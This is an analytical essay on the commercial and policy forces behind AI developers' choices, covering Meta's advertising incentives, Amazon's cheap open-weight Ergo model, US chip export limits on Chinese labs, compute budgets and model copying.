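Advertising pays for Meta's AI research, so Meta has less reason than Anthropic to want programming agents and more reason to want AI that keeps people on Facebook and Instagram. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. OpenAI closed a similar product six months later, but Meta can sell advertisements that its existing audience will see alongside the videos.

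Test results are also consistent with Meta's weaker focus on programming. When Amazon (2026) introduced its model Ergo, it published a comparison that included Meta's Muse Spark Open. Both scored about 86 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Ergo scored 46.2 and Muse Spark Open scored 5.1. However, GDPval-AA barely separates good models from bad ones, since a model that scored zero on Terminal-Bench scored 78.7 on it. Muse Spark Open may also not be Meta's best model.

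Meta has changed its mind about publishing weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it didn't make its money by selling access. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and in April 2026 it released its first Muse Spark model without weights. By December, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) again listed Meta among the American suppliers of open-weight models. These release decisions may show how much Meta hoped to earn from a model, but they don't show that it trained its models for different purposes.

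The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has no shareholders or business to protect. It isn't a frontier developer, but it publishes the weights, data and code of its OLMo language models, so outsiders can see what it trains on. It too trains its models on mathematics and code. In 2024 its researchers coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method they used on mathematics problems and on instructions a program could check.

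The institute's training methods look much like other developers', but its applications differ more. It runs a free search engine for scientific papers, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million for it to build open models for scientific research. Its funders seem to have influenced what the models are for.

### Amazon and Microsoft stop insisting on first place

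In 2026 the chief executives of both Microsoft and Amazon said they could accept others leading at the frontier. Siegler points out that this is easier to say for companies that own large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and aren't in the lead themselves. Microsoft and Amazon could be laggards giving up, as some patent-race models predict, or buyers who have found a cheaper supply.

Amazon had fallen behind. Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models, admitted in June that they "haven't been at the frontier." But he hoped to close the gap within a year, which suggests that Amazon was not leaving the race.

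Amazon had less to lose from trailing the leading AI developers than most other companies that were behind. Its cloud revenue grew 37% in the second quarter, and Eastmoney's *亚马逊亮眼业绩背后* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. If Anthropic improves its models, Amazon gains both as a shareholder and as the owner of data centres that run them.

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which it released on 1 December, fits this position. Ergo is for programming and other business tasks, and costs $1 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $3 per million output tokens. Fried notes that Amazon can give the model away and still make money by running it.

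On Amazon's own programming tasks, Ergo succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. It cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo saves about $12.70 per task but fails about 20 more times in every 100, so if an engineer has to repair every failure, it is cheaper only when a repair costs less than about $64. Amazon has a good reason to sell both models because some of its customers have repair costs below that amount and others have costs above it.

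Ergo also beat the previous generation of closed models on those tasks, including Opus 4.8, which scored 40.8%. It is therefore close to the test case of a cheaper model with the same quality, the outcome that the commercial explanation predicts most clearly.

Amazon looks more like a seller of computing power that wants a cheap supply of models than a company leaving the capability race because it fell behind. It began building the "production line" behind Ergo about 11 months before the launch and says more models will follow. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon will also optimize its partners' models to run on its newest chip. Falling behind may still have made the cheap end of the market more attractive to Amazon. There is less evidence on Microsoft. Fried describes it as making the same bet on cheaper models, but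 Siegler says it still seems to be trying to build frontier models.

Neither reading implies a new direction. Amazon chose a different balance of price and quality from Anthropic, but it built another programming agent.

### What the chip limits changed

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the limits a year later. The restrictions made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers without changing what buyers wanted. No AI customer or investor asked for them, which makes them useful as a test, like the ageing population in the study of medicines. Liang said in 2024 that the chip bans were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been.

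He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to less efficient model designs and training, and the other to learning less from the same data.

DeepSeek changed its methods in ways that suit scarce chips. As a language model writes, it stores data about all the earlier text, which takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, compressed this data to between 5% and 13% of the usual size. DeepSeek also moved to a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token. ChinaTalk's translation puts V2's price at about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's, and Liang said this still left a small profit.

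The limits probably weren't the only cause. According to the interview, the idea for the compressed notes came from a young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek also began in 2023, after the first limits, so it has no earlier work to compare. Developers outside China want efficiency too. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters at a time, although Amazon designs its own chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so efficiency is now valuable everywhere.

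The capabilities that Chinese developers pursued changed much less. DeepSeek kept mathematics and code as its top priorities. In Amazon's comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, against 71.3 for Opus 5.5. On Amazon's private tasks, Kimi scored 58.6 against 85.3, so it may have been better prepared for public tests than for unfamiliar work. MiniMax built a video business even though video uses a lot of computing power. A shortage of chips seems to have influenced how these companies built their models more than what they built them to do.

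### Smaller budgets, similar habits

MiniMax and its Chinese rival Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared them with OpenAI:

| Developer | Research compute over about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

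OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, yet all three spent most of the money on experiments and other work outside the final runs. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction, unlike Z.ai, but its higher share of spending on final runs depends on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. Without that estimate, the share falls to about 12%.

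The figures suggest that companies with very different budgets do research in a similar way. They don't show how much went to programming or mathematics, so they provide little evidence about the direction of development.

### Why similar models may not be independent choices

Part of the similarity comes from copying. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A model trained on Claude's answers picks up some of Claude's programming skill, whether or not its developer would have chosen to train for it. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, so even developers that don't train on another model's answers can soon see what works. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, as Sutskever presumably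 did.

These developers are few, and they differ in country, size and access to chips as well as in ownership. Their owners also backed them because of their aims. Liang set up DeepSeek because he wanted to work on AGI, and Safe Superintelligence's investors knew it had no product when they invested. So the fact that both pursue AGI without many customers doesn't show that a typical company would do the same if it lost its customers.

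A better test would be a developer that lost its funding for reasons unrelated to AI but kept its staff and methods. The crackdown on Chinese hedge funds might have created such a case, but High-Flyer reportedly still managed $8 billion in early 2025 and could keep funding DeepSeek.
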